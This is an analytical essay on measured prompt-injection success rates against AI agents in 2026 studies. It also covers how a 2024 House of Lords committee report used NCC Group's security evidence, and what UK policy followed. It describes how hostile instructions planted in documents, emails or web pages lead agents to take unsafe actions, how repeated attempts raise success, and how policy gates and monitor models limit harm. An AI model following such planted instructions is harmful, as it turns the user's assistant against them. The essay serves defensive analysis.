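Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to about 96%, which *NetInjectBench* (2026) measured for one small model without defences. Some of that range comes from differences between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) put hostile instructions into documents that models were using to write compliance paperwork. The attacks worked 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% against three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5 resisted every simple attempt to override its instructions and 98% of attempts to make it disclose data, so its average mostly reflects other kinds of attack.

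The measured success rate depends as much on the choice of test. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) used attacks that tamper with the user's task, and 11.1% of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which had models answer questions from documents, reported rates of 31% for the same model and 70% for GPT-5. *INFUSE* (2026), which covered many model families, found an average of 19.6% without defences.

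Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten would have been enough to pass 80%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

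The best results are newer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This progress makes pessimism about training look a little overdone. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and an attacker can send the same email to 100,000 people. When the attack success rate for an earlier Anthropic browser product fell to 1%, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* still called that "meaningful risk".

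Telling a model which text is data helps only a little. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, doing so cut the success rate of attacks against Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1% and barely changed the rate for another model, Kimi K2.5. In 2022, Selvi hoped that enough such layers would make a harmful attack nearly impossible in practice. Anley was less hopeful in NCC Group's *Annual Cyber Security Research Report 2025* (2025), calling prompt injection a "high-impact attack technique" and saying that guardrails (filters and instructions around a model) were insufficient as the main control. Developers needed to separate the parts of a system that handle untrusted data from the parts that can do damage.

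*NetInjectBench* gives some support to that advice. It tested agents that manage computer networks, and compared safety instructions in the prompt with a policy gate, a separate program that blocks an important action unless it carries proper authorisation. Strong attacks led to an unsafe action 37.8% of the time with safety instructions alone, 15% of the time with a second model checking the first, and never with the gate. The gate succeeded because none of the attacks carried the authorisation it required, and an attacker who could obtain it would get through. A gate also controls only what a system does. It would have kept the contract in the mailbox, but it couldn't have stopped the stranger's message from making the morning summary false.

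## How the committee used the evidence and what it concluded on security

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited Chris Anley or NCC Group's written evidence (LLM0014) in seven of the 435 footnotes in its February 2024 report (HL Paper 54). Six of the seven are in the chapter on risk. The committee used this evidence to describe threats, but did not cite it in support of any recommendation to the government.

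| Paragraph | What the committee wrote | Evidence cited | Did Anley say it at the hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Models still regurgitate private data | LLM0014 and five others | Yes, in Q26 |
| 114 | LLMs multiply existing threats and don't create new kinds | Anley (Q24) and eight others | Partly; he spoke only of the present |
| 115 | Hostile states, organised crime and unskilled attackers are likely users | LLM0014, Blunsom, NCSC | No |
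| 115 | Phishing, fake websites and voice cloning become easier | Anley (Q24) | Yes |
| 115 | Attackers may use prompt injection or target the models | LLM0014, Anley (Q24), NCSC | Partly, in Q26 |
| 116 | LLMs bring efficiency and lower barriers to entry | Anley (Q24) | Efficiency only |
| 126 | Attackers move first and defences take time | LLM0014, a minister's letter | No |

Anley and NCC Group do not appear in the paragraphs on regulatory capture and conflicts of interest (46 to 57), government strategy (58 to 107) or copyright (228 onwards). Nor do they appear in those on testing and standards (210 to 227), even though the company does security testing. Three of the seven footnotes cite only LLM0014 for NCC Group's view, and they cannot be checked against it because its text is missing.

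### What changed between the hearing and the report

The Communications and Digital Committee names Anley in only one sentence, in paragraph 116, and that sentence is one of the least faithful to his evidence. According to the committee, Anley said that language models currently provide "efficiency and lower barriers to entry", and no game-changing leaps in capability. In the transcript, he describes a small gain in efficiency and a small gain in capability, and doesn't mention barriers to entry.

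The ideas overlap, but the claim about a lower barrier is more worrying because a lower barrier enables attacks by people who couldn't attack anyone before, whereas a small gain in capability may only help an existing criminal do slightly more. The claim about a lower barrier may come from LLM0014, in which case the footnote is incomplete. It could also come from Jain, who answered the same question by discussing the "accessibility and democratisation" of disinformation tools.

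The committee repeated Anley's warning that even a moderate gain for attackers matters, but did not credit him. It gave under-prepared systems as the reason, instead of the growth of ransomware that Anley had cited, and used WannaCry as an example. That 2017 attack affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million.

In paragraph 114 the committee cited Anley's answer and eight other sources to support a forecast for the next three years. His answer described only what NCC Group could verify in September 2023, so it can't justify the forecast, though the other sources may. The committee also wrote in the same paragraph that the risks were not qualitatively new. Anley's evidence in Q26 arguably counts against this, because nobody could trick a language model or extract its training data before such models existed. The committee itself listed attacks of this kind in the next paragraph.

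The committee made a smaller mistake when it cited only Anley for the idea that criminals can use cloned voices to get past security checks. Anley had mentioned cloned voices as a tool for fraud, but Blunsom brought up banks that identify customers by voice. Blunsom therefore deserved some of the credit, which matters because voice cloning is the only technique that the committee singled out in its main security recommendation.

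### The prompt injection footnote

Footnote 187 cites Anley's answer to Q24 for the sentence on prompt injection, but that answer is about criminals using models. He discussed the models' own weaknesses in Q26. This is probably a clerical error. The committee made a similar one with Jain, citing Q24 and Q25 for a figure he gave in Q26. Elsewhere it gave the wrong document numbers for evidence from OpenAI and from David Barber of University College London.

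The definition in the same footnote is a more serious mistake. The committee defined prompt injection as entering a text prompt that lets the attacker "bypass safety protocols", which describes a jailbreak. This definition treats the attacker as the person typing, so it leaves out attacks in which a stranger sends an email containing instructions that someone else's assistant follows. A reader would also look for the wrong remedy, trying to make the model refuse more firmly instead of limiting what it is permitted to do.

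The confusion was common in 2023, and the NCSC had published a definition nearly as broad. But the committee had most of the information it needed to avoid it. In paragraph 21 it predicted that developers would connect models to email, web search and companies' internal processes, which makes the indirect attack possible. It treated this as a product trend and didn't return to it under security. The footnote also cites an NCSC post of August 2023, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, which warned that a model can't inherently tell an instruction from data.

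The committee discussed Anley's warning about leaked training data under data protection rather than security. It wrote that safeguards against such leaks were "not robust", citing an academic survey. It then asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, for clearer guidance, including on what people can do if a developer has already trained a model on their data and released it. The committee did not take up his point about models that make security decisions, such as recognising a face.

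### How much harm the committee expected

Anley had called the increase in cyber risk "small to moderate". The committee expected the most immediate security risks to have impacts "ranging from minor to moderate". The phrases look alike, but Anley was estimating how much AI had added to a risk, while the committee was estimating total harm to the country. It used the levels in the government's National Risk Register:

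| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | £ millions |
| Limited | 9–40 | £ tens of millions |
| Moderate | 41–200 | £ hundreds of millions |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | £ billions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | £ tens of billions |

On this scale, a small percentage increase in a very costly crime could be "significant", while a doubling of a rare one could be "minor". The £92 million that WannaCry cost the NHS counts only as "limited", so attacks several times as expensive would be consistent with the committee's forecast.

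The forecast also covered terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, but the committee didn't give each its own level. For cyber-attacks, its reasonable worst case was that criminals using LLMs would infect more systems in critical public services or national infrastructure, though it gave no figure. It concluded overall, in paragraph 128, that the most immediate danger came from LLMs making existing malicious activities easier, and it asked the government to work with industry "at pace" to expand existing defences.

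The committee thought catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, because more capable models were coming and open models were spreading. In one of its scenarios, agents move around the internet semi-autonomously, carry out sophisticated exploits, use payment systems and improve themselves. In another, a model connected to the water, gas or electricity supply suddenly fails, and engineers struggle to repair it because they can't trace how it works.

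This forecast is loosely worded, which matters for cyber security. In paragraph 130 the committee described a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" over £10 billion in damage. In paragraph 140, where it gave the forecast, it wrote of thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. Cyber-attacks usually cause financial damage and few or no deaths. An attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under paragraph 130 but wouldn't contradict the forecast in paragraph 140.

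Professor Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It wanted the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to publish a list of warning indicators as an immediate priority. It also asked the government for a public register of AI risks, because dangers were hard to compare without shared terms.

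### Anley's advice and the committee's recommendations

Anley advised the government to carry out the White Paper. He wanted existing regulators to apply their knowledge of their own sectors, with a central body to convene them and keep watch. He accepted there was a skills gap, but thought the regulators and security bodies were "already very much across this issue".

The committee supported the same plan but was much less impressed with its delivery. It wrote to ten regulators about their staff and powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no AI governance specialists and no data scientists, and the medicines regulator had one and a half AI governance specialists. The government's central support teams had 23 people. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, regulators who gave evidence still didn't know how those teams would work.

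This suggests Anley was too optimistic about regulators in general, though perhaps not about the three he named: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. The CMA employed nine data scientists and 20 technologists. The survey did not cover the other two.

The committee went further on testing than Anley, who had only called outside validation important. In paragraph 219 it asked for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results going to the government. It also wanted powers to suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down.

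The committee thought relying on voluntary promises was naïve. The upheaval at OpenAI in late 2023 had shown that the executives who make such promises can be replaced suddenly, and the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. If a company released a dangerous model anyway, it was unclear who in government could make the company stop.

Good tests barely existed. McLean said that AI had nothing to match even the first stage of a drug trial. The committee accepted that a model's size, its cost and the computing power used to train it are not reliable predictors of how dangerous it is, and it proposed a mixture of measures that could change with the technology. It also rejected "extensive primary legislation" aimed solely at LLMs. That is hard to reconcile with its request for recall powers, because ministers would presumably need some new law to take them.

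### Did the committee adopt NCC Group's recommendations?

NCC Group (2024) used a headline about adopted recommendations, but its text made the more modest claim that the report reflected the company's "insights into the threat landscape". The footnotes support what the text claimed.

NCC Group (2023) had published seven requests before the hearing, and the committee made similar recommendations on most of them, including stronger regulators, more skills and accredited technical standards. The committee wanted mandatory tests, though it didn't say that someone other than the developer must run them. It also wanted better training datasets, but mainly so that developers could get material fairly from copyright owners, whereas NCC Group had wanted to protect British languages and values. None of the committee's recommendations clearly matched the company's request that people be able to see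 where AI is in use.

However, the committee credited other people for these ideas. It cited the Law Society and the entrepreneur Baoli Zhao, among others, on compulsory testing. It cited the audit firm Holistic AI on audits, along with Hayley Fletcher of the CMA, who saw a role for both regulators and third parties. Some of the recommendations that NCC Group welcomed in February were not among its published requests. The call for systems that are "safe by design" closely follows Russell's complaint at the hearing that companies were trying to make AI systems safe instead of trying to make safe AI systems.

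Footnotes don't record every influence on a report, and members may well have remembered Anley's evidence when they discussed testing. But many witnesses wanted broadly the same things, so "adopts" is too strong a word. The report used NCC Group's account of the threat and reached policy conclusions that the company happened to like.

### What the government did

Before publication, the committee asked the government whether it was expanding its defences against these threats. The government declined to say. For cyber security, it listed the National Cyber Strategy, work in the Cabinet Office, and research by AISI and a new central risk team.

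The government formally responded on 2 May 2024. UK Parliament's record also lists letters between Baroness Stowell and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, before and after that response. The government had already stated its position on compulsory rules in its response to the White Paper consultation, published four days after the committee's report. There it accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but only once the risks were better understood. It also announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise and promised to consult on a risk register, moving closer to the committee's position on both points.

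The committee and the government disagreed mostly about the timing of mandatory tests. The committee wanted powers in place before a dangerous model appeared, while the government wanted to understand the danger before writing the law. The immaturity of the tests supports waiting, but the lack of warning signs is a stronger argument against it, because a government that waits for better understanding needs some way to know when it has waited too long.

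The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, nearly ten months after its publication and after the Conservatives had lost power in July. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Stowell moved a motion to "take note" of the report, which let peers discuss it without committing ministers to anything. Lord Vallance of Balham replied for Labour, according to Hansard. Labour had promised that July to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, which was closer to what the committee wanted, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

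Testing has made the most progress. AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, can now measure in detail how well a new model attacks a network, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. But the government set it up without legal powers to demand access to a model or delay its release, so its tests don't address the committee's worry about companies that won't cooperate.

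The government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. The code includes indirect prompt injection, which the committee's definition had left out. It also recommends using independent security testers. This is similar to Anley's advice in Q26 but much weaker than the compulsory validation that NCC Group had requested in writing.

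Legislation has concentrated on the organisations that attackers target. A Commons committee took evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 3 February 2026, and the shadow minister, Ben Spencer, raised recent attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and M&S (Hansard, 2026). The bill would strengthen security duties for essential services, data centres and some IT suppliers, but these duties would not require anyone to test a language model. They would apply whether or not an attacker used AI, which is sensible because investigators often can't tell.

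### When a product becomes an offensive capability

If the White Paper proved insufficient, Anley wanted governments to discuss, arguably internationally, when to start regulating AI as "an offensive capability". This would be a large change from product regulation, in which a regulator checks whether something is safe enough to sell and intervenes if it turns out to be faulty. Export controls and arms treaties restrict who can obtain something, and a state may block a sale even if the product works perfectly, because working well may be what makes it dangerous.

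The committee didn't take up the idea. Its proposed recall and take-down powers are ordinary product regulation, and it judged that banning highly capable open models would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". Its request for warning indicators was more relevant to Anley's question than the committee may have realised, because a government needs an agreed way to recognise when to change its approach.

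On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This resembled the shift Anley had described, except that the United States acted alone.
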